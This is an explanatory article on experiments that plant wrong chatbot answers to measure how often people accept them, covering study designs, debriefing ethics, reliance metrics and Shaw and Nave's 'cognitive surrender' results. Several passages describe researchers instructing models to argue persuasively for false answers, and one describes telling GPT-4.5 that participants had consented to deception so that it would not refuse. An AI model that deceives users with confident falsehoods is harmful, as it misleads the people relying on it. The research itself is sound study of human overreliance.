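# Experiments that plant wrong answers in chatbot output to see whether people accept them

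## What is a planted-error experiment?

A planted-error experiment measures how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. Researchers give participants questions, let them consult a chatbot while they answer, and deliberately make some of the chatbot's answers wrong. They then count how often participants submit those wrong answers. Psychologists, computer scientists and education researchers run these experiments, and their set-ups vary widely.

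In one trial, a participant in a university laboratory might read a short puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Next to the puzzle is a chat window with an AI assistant, which the participant may use or ignore. When the participant types in the question, the assistant replies that the ball costs ten cents and adds a line or two of reasoning. The correct answer is five cents, because a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. The participant then types a final answer and moves on to the next puzzle.

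Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran trials of this form with 359 people. The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Many people have seen the original puzzles, so the experiment used seven reworded ones. The chat window ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

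A wrong-advice trial is a question that the chatbot answers incorrectly, and a participant adopts the wrong answer by giving it as their own. The control group answers the same questions without the chatbot, or without whichever feature the researchers are testing. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the control group was the 121 of 359 participants who had no chat window.

### The vocabulary

The chatbots in these experiments run on language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. The resulting prose is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call false output hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines as plausible output that departs from the source, policy or evidence it should reflect. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance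 to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that fabrications appear in the same confident language as facts. This makes them hard to spot for a reader who judges by style. A planted error imitates a hallucination but often isn't strictly one, because the model may have been instructed to give a wrong answer.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues treat both as behaviors, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time. Overreliance is also not necessarily foolish, because accepting a wrong answer may have been reasonable if the system had been right nineteen times out of twenty.

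Automation bias, a term from earlier research on pilots and other people who work with automatic systems, is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person does the wrong thing because the system recommended it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a faulty alert. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Planted-error experiments with chatbots study commission errors almost entirely. Shaw and Nave consider "automation bias" too narrow for what they observed and propose "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts AI output with minimal scrutiny and stops deliberating.

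That is a claim about what a person is thinking, and their final answer is only limited evidence of it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting a dubious reply, checking it, and relying on it. A person may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all of the 18 studies they tabulated measured reliance, but few measured suspicion directly.

### Why researchers plant the errors

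Chatbots make mistakes on their own, so a researcher could watch how people respond to those mistakes, but the results would be hard to interpret. Chatbots tend to err on hard questions, which people working alone might also get wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, gets 50 wrong, and its users hand in its wrong answer on 40 of those 50. If people working alone would have missed 35 of the same 50, the chatbot misled its users far less often than the count of 40 suggests.

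Differences among users are a further complication. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory, participants who trusted AI more opened the chat window more often, and those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less. Outside the laboratory, the people who rely most on a chatbot are probably also unusual in other ways, including how well they would do without it.

Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin flip decides whether a person gets a right or a wrong answer to a puzzle, then the puzzle is equally hard in both cases and the people are, on average, equally able. Any systematic difference in their final answers comes from the advice. The control group shows how often people would have failed unaided. Shaw and Nave's participants, however, chose for themselves whether to consult the assistant, so any figure that covers only those who did describes a self-selected group.

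Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, give another reason to plant errors. Following a chatbot's advice is usually rational, and when the advice is good, a person who defers without thinking ends up with the same answer as a person who weighs it carefully. Researchers can tell the two apart only when the advice is bad.

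Some researchers study the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own instead of planting them. In a study by Bean and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, members of the public used a language model to work through ten clinical scenarios. They identified conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. These results don't show how much of the shortfall came from people accepting wrong advice and how much from other causes, such as describing the symptoms badly.

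### Ways of planting a wrong answer

For each puzzle, Shaw and Nave's software sent GPT-4o an instruction, hidden from participants, telling it which answer to give. On any other subject, the assistant behaved as usual. Participants could object or ask for another explanation and get a reply. This method gives researchers less control, because the model writes a new argument each time, and two people who receive the same wrong answer may read arguments of different quality. The wrong answers are also ones that people find tempting, on puzzles that a current chatbot would ordinarily solve, so a participant who writes "ten cents" may well have reached that answer without the chatbot.

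Hidden instructions can also plant errors in longer texts. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the researchers had a model write accurate travel recommendations for Copenhagen and then alter them into false claims that a participant could check. They also told the model to justify any false claim a participant asked about. Afterward, they looked for the false claims in the finished itineraries. This resembles everyday use more closely than a puzzle does, since the errors appear among many true statements.

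Other researchers prepare the answers in advance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) invented a chatbot called Theta and told participants it was a prototype built on technology similar to ChatGPT's. For each of 12 factual questions with two possible answers, they prepared a correct and an incorrect reply by asking ChatGPT to explain why each answer was right. They removed the explanation from some replies and added links to others. Each participant saw eight questions, and Theta got half of them wrong. Everyone shown a given reply read the same words, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the explanation or the links.

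Using prepared text removes the conversation. Participants could write a follow-up question to Theta but never saw a response. Kim and colleagues chose this restriction because a live model would have made different mistakes with different people. The prepared text still varied in quality. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, while none of the correct ones did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Language models apparently contradict themselves sometimes when they argue for a falsehood, so the researchers compared the flawed explanations with the rest.

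Researchers can also get wrong answers without asking the model for them, by choosing questions it is known to fail. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write such details down online, and a model trained mostly on text tends to make them up. The model in the experiment, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the six questions wrong. Its errors were real hallucinations, whereas errors written on instruction may not have the same tone and detail. In a field experiment cited by Blanchard and colleagues, Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that were beyond the AI's abilities.

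The weakness is that no participant sees the chatbot answer the same question correctly. The researchers can compare people with and without the chatbot, but they cannot compare good and bad advice on the same question. The questions are odd by design, and the method works less well as models improve. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the other details right. Using a live model also caused practical problems. In the first study, the tool returned nothing for about a tenth of requests, so from the second study on the researchers replayed wrong answers they had recorded earlier, three for each question, drawn at random.

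Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used the most deliberate errors. Their participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and explicitly allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. This design records each participant's original answer and the whole conversation, and lets the researchers control how often the advisor is right. The other methods mostly lack these features.

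The chatbot in this experiment was set up to argue for false positions, unlike an ordinary chatbot that gets a fact wrong. The results therefore apply most directly to systems that someone has set up to mislead, and they may overstate how persuasive a simple mistake is. Control over the argument was also incomplete, because GPT-4.5 had trouble defending some of the false positions coherently.

In education, researchers can plant errors in a tutor's feedback at a fixed rate. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) assigned 252 learners to mathematics feedback that contained errors in none, half or all of its instances, or to no feedback. Comparing several error rates lets researchers test whether more errors do more harm, and the group without feedback lets them test whether a flawed tutor is better than none. A tutor that is always wrong is unrealistic, though,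 and learners may notice. The main outcome was learning, measured as the gain from a test before the lesson to one after it. This doesn't directly measure whether learners accepted the errors, because a learner can accept a wrong hint and still do well later, or reject it and learn nothing.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested planted errors in a setting closer to a real online course. The details appear in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. The team built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error on each topic. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search the web while they worked, and they earned a small bonus for reporting a faulty reply with a button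 beneath it. Another group used the chatbot without the errors. Because participants could check the chatbot's replies, a failure to notice an error means more here than in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues, which forbade looking things up.

### Who takes part, and what they are told

Most participants are university students or paid online workers. Shaw and Nave tested some people in private cubicles at a university laboratory and others online, asking the online group not to use outside aids. For their first experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited psychology undergraduates, average age about 22, from a participant pool; students in such pools typically take part for course credit. Kim and colleagues recruited 320 American adults through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for money. They accepted only workers with at least 100 earlier tasks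 and an approval rating of 95 percent or more, and paid each $3.75 for a session of about 15 minutes. Marcoccia and colleagues also used Prolific, at a base rate of £0.30 for six questions. Pay that low gives participants little reason to think for long about a question, which may account for some of their readiness to accept a chatbot's answer.

Researchers usually exclude the least attentive participants, because random clicks provide no useful data. Jones and colleagues included very easy questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and excluded anyone who missed one. After this and other exclusions, 123 of 140 people remained. Such checks may also remove some of the people most inclined to copy an answer without reading it.

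These experiments require some concealment. If participants knew that half the replies were false, they would be on guard for errors, and the researchers would learn little about how people ordinarily use a chatbot. So participants consent to the study without being told about the planted errors, and the researchers explain them afterwards in a debriefing. Shaw and Nave, Kim and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues all had approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews a university's research on people.

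Jones and colleagues give the fullest account of how this deception works. Their consent form warned that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. The instructions told participants that they would talk with "an advisor", that it might not always be correct, and that they should think critically, but did not mention that the advisor was a language model or that it had a side to argue. The researchers also told GPT-4.5 that the participant had agreed to temporary deception, presumably so that it would not refuse the task.

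The warnings probably reduce adoption, because a person who has just read that a study involves deception is likely to be more suspicious than someone opening a chatbot at home. Still, the deception seems to have worked reasonably well. When Jones and colleagues asked participants whether the advisor's errors looked like honest mistakes or deliberate misdirection, participants gave the two explanations nearly equal ratings, even if their advisor had been wrong in all of the first four conversations.

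Debriefing also has to correct any false beliefs the experiment created. Kim and colleagues reminded participants that some of Theta's replies may have contained inaccurate information. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, and gave them a list of every question with its correct answer. The list seems the better practice, because a general reminder wouldn't tell someone who came away believing that most South Americans live in Brazil that this belief was false.

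## How is adoption of a wrong answer measured?

A participant who submits the planted answer may have believed it before using the chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. They can ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, or give the same questions to a control group that answers without the chatbot.

### Asking first or comparing groups

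Asking participants for an answer before showing them advice comes from research on how people use advice from other people. In this "judge-advisor" design, the judge answers a question, sees the advisor's recommendation, and answers again. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants worked on four-option logic problems. In one, a physician argues that people in their country get fewer ulcers than people in two similar countries, citing much lower rates of prescriptions for ulcer medicine. Participants had to pick the extra fact that would most strengthen the argument. They chose alone, then saw the problem again with an AI system's recommendation and could change their choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 asked for an answer first.

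The judge-advisor design probably understates how often people accept errors when they go straight to a chatbot, because committing to an answer first makes participants think about the question. *Knowing About Knowing* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who used this step and two other devices to reduce overreliance. The devices worked better than simple explanations of the AI's advice.

Shaw and Nave's layout is closer to everyday use because the chat window is available from the start. But participants don't answer alone first, so researchers can't see whether any of them changed their mind, and can only compare their answers with those of a separate control group.

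### One example, several measures

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people each answer one four-option question before and after seeing wrong advice. At first, 50 choose the correct answer, 20 choose the wrong answer that the researchers planted in the advice, and 30 choose another wrong answer. After seeing the advice, 15 of the 50 and 21 of the 30 switch to the planted answer, and nobody else changes. The final count is 35 correct answers, 56 planted ones and 9 other wrong ones. A control group of 100 gives the same mix of answers as these people gave at first.

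| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | planted final answers ÷ all wrong-advice trials | 56 ÷ 100 = 56% |
| Follow rate | planted final answers where the person consulted the chatbot ÷ trials where the person consulted it | 56 ÷ 100 = 56% if everyone does |
| Switch rate | switches to the planted answer ÷ trials with a different first answer | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |
| Correct answers lost | correct first answers changed to the planted one ÷ correct first answers | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |
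| Accuracy drop | control group's accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice | 50% − 35% = 15 points |
| Risk ratio | share wrong with wrong advice ÷ share wrong in the control group | 65% ÷ 50% = 1.30 |

Final agreement includes people who would have given the planted answer without the advice, which matters most for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat and ball. Subtracting the control group's 20 percent from the final agreement of 56 percent leaves 36 points that the advice can account for.

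The follow rate differs from final agreement only when people can choose whether to consult the chatbot. Suppose they opened the chat window on 60 of the 100 trials, and gave 45 of their 56 planted answers on those 60. The follow rate is then 75 percent, but it describes only the people who chose to ask. Comparing them with the control group would be misleading, because that group also contains people who would never have asked. Calculating the accuracy drop over everyone who had the chat window avoids this problem, but it dilutes the effect with trials on which nobody saw the advice, which were nearly half of the trials in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

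The switch rate leaves out people who already agreed with the wrong advice, but it combines people who started out correct with people who started with another wrong answer, and these groups switch at quite different rates. In the example, 30 percent of the first group switched, against 70 percent of the second. Suppose the questions are harder, so that only 20 people start out correct and 60 start with another wrong answer. If each group switches at the same rate as before, 6 and 42 people switch, and the overall switch rate rises from 45 to 60 percent even though neither group has become more likely to switch. With two-option questions, everyone who disagrees with wrong advice must have started out correct, so the switch rate equals the share of correct answers lost.

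The accuracy drop and the risk ratio measure harm rather than influence, so the 21 people whom the chatbot moved from one wrong answer to another don't affect either figure. The risk ratio also depends heavily on how often people answer wrongly without the chatbot. A 15-point drop in accuracy gives a ratio of 1.30 if half the control group is wrong, but 2.50 if only a tenth of it is. If 80 percent of the control group is wrong, the ratio can't exceed 1.25 even if the chatbot misleads everyone.

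Researchers who have a control group but no first answers from the advised people can still estimate the switch rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining human and AI judgments across ten existing datasets, four of which lacked those first answers. For these four, Berger and colleagues divided the increase over the control group by the largest increase possible. If A is the share of advised people who give the AI's answer and C is the share of the control group who give it, the estimate is (A − C) ÷ (1 − C). In the example, this is 0.36 ÷ 0.80, or 45 percent, which matches the switch rate observed directly. The match is rougher with real data, because two groups of different people would never give exactly the same answers without advice. Berger and colleagues entered zero when the estimate for a question was negative, which raises the average,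 and when the whole control group already agreed with the AI, which lowers it.

The word "overreliance" can refer to several of these quantities. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional approach that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person started out wrong. Their own formula counts only correct first answers that became wrong, and divides them by the number of trials on which the person's first answer disagreed with the advice. In the example, the traditional approach gives 65 percent and the formula gives 15 ÷ 80, or 19 percent. Readers need to check the denominator before comparing overreliance across experiments.

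### Switching by chance

People sometimes change an answer on a second look for reasons unrelated to the advice. If a tenth of the 80 people who disagreed would have switched to the planted answer anyway, the advice caused only 28 of the 36 switches. A long gap between the two answers makes this problem worse. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, doctors classified growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, then did so again with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some of their diagnoses would surely have changed without the advice. The best safeguard is a group that answers twice and gets no advice.

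Jones and colleagues calculated how often participants would switch answers by chance. In the final conversation the advisor always opposed the participant's first answer, and each question had only two options, so any change of mind counted as a success for the advisor. The researchers set the chance of switching at (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a chance of zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no confidence. They picked questions on which each person felt unsure, with an average confidence of 21 percent, so the baseline was about 40 percent. Among participants whose advisor had been wrong in every earlier conversation, 61 percent switched, which is only about 20 points above chance.

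The formula assumes that an unsure person flips a coin again for the second answer. People tend to stand by what they have already said, so the 40 percent baseline is probably too high, and the advisor's real effect was probably larger than 20 points. But Jones and colleagues preregistered the baseline (filed it in advance), so they couldn't have chosen it to suit the results.

### Telling right advice from wrong

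Low adoption of wrong answers doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a person who ignores the chatbot completely never adopts its planted errors but also never benefits from its correct answers. Many researchers therefore include trials with correct advice as well and report two numbers. Raees and Papangelis credit this pair of measures to Schemmer and colleagues (2023).

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of people who start out wrong, receive correct advice and switch to it.
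- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of people who start out correct, receive wrong advice and keep their answer.

Suppose the example also had 100 trials with correct advice, on which 50 people started out wrong and 30 of them switched to the correct answer. Relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent. Relative self-reliance is 35 ÷ 50, or 70 percent, which is the share of correct answers that people kept after losing the other 30 percent. Neither number includes the 20 people who already held the planted answer, although the chatbot may have harmed them by confirming it.

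Signal detection theory goes a step further. It was developed for tasks in which a person must pick out a signal from noise, and Berger and colleagues, following earlier work, apply it to picking out correct advice. They look only at trials on which the person first disagreed with the AI. The hit rate (H) is the share of correct advice that people switch to, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of wrong advice that they switch to. Two formulas then separate discrimination, written d′, from general willingness to follow advice, written c:

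d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

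In the example, H is 60 percent and F is the switch rate of 45 percent, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38 and c is −0.06. A second group that switched to 80 percent of correct advice and 68 percent of wrong advice would have almost the same d′, 0.37, but a c of −0.65. This group would be about as good at spotting errors as the first but would follow all advice more readily, so it would need a different remedy from a group that is worse at spotting errors. Measuring only its responses to the planted errors would make it look far more gullible than the first group.

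People can also be too reluctant to accept the AI's answer. Across their ten datasets, which included skin-cancer images, hotel reviews and deepfake videos, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were weak at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a c of about 0.6, which means they tended not to switch.

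A single combined score can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a gap well within chance, so the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

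When questions have only two options, the signal-detection model's d′ partly measures what people knew beforehand, as well as how carefully they examined the advice. Every hit comes from a person who started out wrong, and every false alarm from a person who started out correct. People who know the answer are likely to resist wrong advice for that reason alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to counting every acceptance of wrong advice as an equal failure. Following the AI is a small mistake if the person's own answer was about as likely to be wrong as the AI's, and a large one if it was much more likely to be right. They suggest measuring how much the mistakes reduce performance. Suppose that always trusting either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall, gives 70 percent accuracy, and that an ideal decision-maker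 who weighs each case perfectly reaches 90 percent. Combining the two can then add at most 20 points. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as the participants did might reach 86 percent, while the participants reach 74. Four of the 20 points are then lost because participants followed the AI too often or too rarely, and 12 because they followed it in the wrong cases.

This split is more informative than an error count, but it suits planted-error experiments less well because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the AI is right. Participants who don't know that the researchers falsified half the replies can't meet that standard.

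### Answers that don't fit a multiple-choice question

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 160 has a weight of 0.6. The measure is undefined if the first guess already equals the advice.

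Longer chatbot replies are harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a person may accept a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or take three sentences from a paragraph and reject the fourth. They suggest comparing a person's drafts from before and after the conversation, for example by counting the edits between them. Edit counts show how much text a person adopted, but not whether it was wrong. When researchers plant false claims, as in the Copenhagen itineraries, they can check this by searching the finished text for each one.

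### Confidence and trust

Most researchers also ask people how sure they are, usually with a slider from 0 to 100. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, participants rated their confidence once, for all the puzzles together. A single rating can show whether having a chatbot made people surer overall, but not whether they were sure of a particular wrong answer. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately.

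Jones and colleagues took a confidence rating before and after each conversation and combined it with the chosen answer to give a score. Someone who is 60 percent confident in an answer the advisor opposes starts at −60, and if they end up 40 percent confident in the advisor's answer, they finish at +40. Half the difference, 50 points, is the measured shift. The score also registers people who waver without changing their answer, while the switch rate misses them. But confidence is poor evidence of knowledge. When 90 students tried the 30 questions in advance, their average confidence was 64 percent and their accuracy 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

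People's ratings of how much they trust or rely on a chatbot predict their behaviour only loosely, though ratings are much easier to collect than responses to planted errors. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included ratings of some kind. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. To explain the gap, Raees and Papangelis suggest that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, in which case their trust is a poor guide to what they do when it disagrees. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no better option.

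People may adopt an advisor's answer and still say they are unlikely to follow its advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, some participants had an advisor that was wrong in the first four conversations. Most of them adopted its answer in the final conversation, but when then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average of 2.5 out of 7. Part of the gap may arise because they gave the rating after learning whether that last answer was correct.

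## How often do people accept a chatbot's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles?

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who asked the chatbot about a puzzle and got a wrong answer submitted that answer about 80 percent of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many would have given the same wrong answer without help. Based on the experiment's other results, wrong advice still seems to have made the people who asked for it miss nearly 60 percent of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

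### The puzzles

Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005 with three puzzles, one of them the bat and ball. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the task is to work out how long it takes to cover half the lake. The correct answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day. The tempting answer of 24 days is quick to check, because a lake half covered on day 24 would be fully covered on day 25.

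The test works well for planting errors because participants can check the tempting answer with simple arithmetic. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), an interview with both researchers, Shaw says that people working alone get about half the puzzles right and generally give either the correct answer or the tempting one.

Psychologists disagree about why people get these puzzles wrong. The usual explanation is that they go with the first answer that comes to mind because checking takes effort. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, examined how long people took over the puzzles and concluded that this kind of mental laziness plays only a limited role. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, point out that the puzzles are maths problems, which most research using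 the test has glossed over. A person who submits a chatbot's "24 days" may therefore have tried to check it but lacked the maths to do so.

### What people did with the advice

The table compares the 238 participants who had a chat window with the 121 who worked alone.

| | No chatbot | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the advice, if they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
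| Correct final answers, whether or not they opened the chat | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice, 20.2 percent of the time compared with 7.3 percent. But they still accepted most of the wrong advice, and people whose chatbot was wrong did worse than people who had no chatbot.

Participants with the chat window were also more confident, with an average rating of 77.0 out of 100 against 65.3 in the control group. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong-advice puzzles rose. Some of the extra confidence was justified. About half the advice was correct, so people with the chat window solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent in the control group. If a confidence rating is read as an expected score, the control group overestimated itself by about 20 points and the chatbot group by about 26. The chatbot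 therefore increased overconfidence by about 6 points, roughly half of the 11.7-point difference in confidence.

### What the 80 percent figure includes

The 79.8 percent follow rate counts only trials in which the participant opened the chat. Across all wrong-advice trials, participants followed the advice about 42 percent of the time.

In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer is no substitute for letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. That choice is indeed part of what researchers want to observe, but Shaw and Nave do not report how the people who opened the chat would have done without it.

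Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, a drop of 14.3 points across all trials. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the whole drop came from the 52.8 percent of trials on which people opened the chat, and accuracy on those trials fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. Their second experiment supports this assumption, because people who opened the chat at most once did about as well as people working without it.

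The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of 25.2 ÷ 0.544, or about 46 points. People who opened the chat and received correct advice were right 92.7 percent of the time, so without it they would have been right about 46 percent of the time, almost exactly the control group's score. On average, then, people who opened the chat were no worse at solving these puzzles than anyone else.

When people opened the chat and received wrong advice, they gave the planted answer on 80 of every 100 trials. They answered correctly on about 19, whereas without the chatbot they would have done so on about 46. The wrong advice therefore replaced a correct answer on about 27 trials, only about a third of the 80. On the other 53 or so, people would have been wrong anyway, most of them probably with the same tempting answer.

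The more informative figure is the share of correct answers lost among people who consulted the chatbot, which was 27 out of 46, or 59 percent. This estimate is rough, since sampling error alone would allow anything from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. The true margin is somewhat wider because the published standard errors treat seven answers from one person as if they came from seven people.

The other 53 planted answers are harder to interpret. Some of these people had probably already thought of 24 days and asked the chatbot to confirm it. Others may have had no answer in mind and copied the first one they saw. A planted answer that almost nobody reaches alone, such as 31 days for the lily pads, would have made copying much easier to detect. Shaw and Nave planted the tempting answer because their theory concerns how intuition and deliberation compete, but this makes the follow rate a poor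 measure of influence.

### Repeating the experiment

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments with the same puzzles, one adding a time limit and the other adding payment and feedback. In the groups without these additions, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice 74.6 percent of the time in the second experiment and 80.0 percent in the third. Both experiments replicated the original result, with online as well as laboratory participants. But the same team ran all three experiments with the same seven puzzles and the same model, so the replications provide little evidence about other kinds of reasoning problems.

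The researchers then pooled 9,593 trials from 1,372 people, including 81 who had taken the first experiment online. They sorted the trials on which people opened the chat and received wrong advice into three groups:

- On 73.2 percent, people gave the planted answer. Shaw and Nave count these as cognitive surrender.
- On 19.7 percent, people rejected the advice and answered correctly. They count these as cognitive offloading, their term for using AI to help with one's own reasoning.
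- On 7.1 percent, people rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong.

Shaw and Nave also report that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" with correct advice than with wrong advice. This is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than the percentages do. In the first experiment, 71.0 percent of answers were correct with correct advice and 31.5 percent with wrong advice. Those are odds of about 2.4 to 1 and 0.46 to 1, a ratio of about 5. Their statistical model gave about 14 for the same comparison because it estimates the ratio for a given person on a given puzzle. That ratio is larger than the ratio for group averages whenever people differ a lot in ability and puzzles differ a lot in difficulty.

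Both ratios compare correct advice with wrong advice, so neither separates the harm a chatbot does from the help it gives. In the first experiment, the gap between correct and wrong advice was 39.5 points, of which 25.2 were gains from correct advice and 14.3 were losses from wrong advice. A chatbot that helped people a great deal when it was right and did them no harm when it was wrong would also produce a large gap.

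### Other reasoning problems

Jones and colleagues found a 61 percent switch rate on questions that included logic and probability, close to the 59 percent estimated from Shaw and Nave's data. The agreement is partly luck, because everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiment had to talk to the advisor about questions they already felt unsure of.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used harder material, logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants received advice from a language model, and some of it was wrong. The researchers tried several changes to the model's replies, including highlighting uncertain passages and leaving the answer implicit. Both helped people keep their own correct answers. People also used good advice less, although that decline was not statistically significant. The two changes seem to have made people more reluctant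 to follow advice in general, and there is little evidence that people became better at spotting wrong advice.

People therefore accept wrong answers on longer reasoning problems too, but there is no good reason to assume the 80 percent figure applies to them. Anyone can check the answer to the lily pad puzzle in a few seconds, but an LSAT question takes minutes to check and has several plausible answers, so a person who follows bad advice on one may have had no practical way to find the error.

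### A third system of thought

Shaw and Nave designed their experiments to test a theory of how AI changes thinking. Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman, have divided thinking into System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Nave gives adding two and two as an example of System 1 and multiplying 1,347 by 12 as an example of System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that a machine performs outside the brain. It is automated, depends on training data, and responds to the user in real time.

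On the two-system view, System 1 supplies a quick answer and System 2 takes over when something seems wrong. Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent answer from an AI can arrive before a person has formed an intuition, or can remove the feeling that anything is wrong, so that System 2 never starts. They describe several routes a decision can take. In offloading, the person keeps reasoning and gives the AI part of the work. In cognitive surrender, the person thinks briefly, asks the AI, and takes its answer without checking. In autopilot, a more extreme route, the person gives the question to the AI without thinking about it.

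In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave compares offloading to using a calculator, where the person stays in charge of the reasoning. He says that in surrender, the person adopts the AI's decision as their own without noticing they have handed the decision over. He and Shaw don't think surrender is necessarily irrational.

They distinguish surrender, which they see as a general dependence on AI for one's judgments, from automation bias, which they see as a matter of specific errors. Nave told the Capitol Forum audience to look for two signs of surrender: people do worse with a faulty AI than with no AI, yet become more confident.

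### Is surrender different from automation bias?

Both signs, worse performance and greater confidence, appeared in the data, but automation bias would also produce them. A pilot misled by a faulty alert does worse than a pilot with no alert. People who believe a source is usually right would be expected to feel more confident, whether or not they have stopped thinking.

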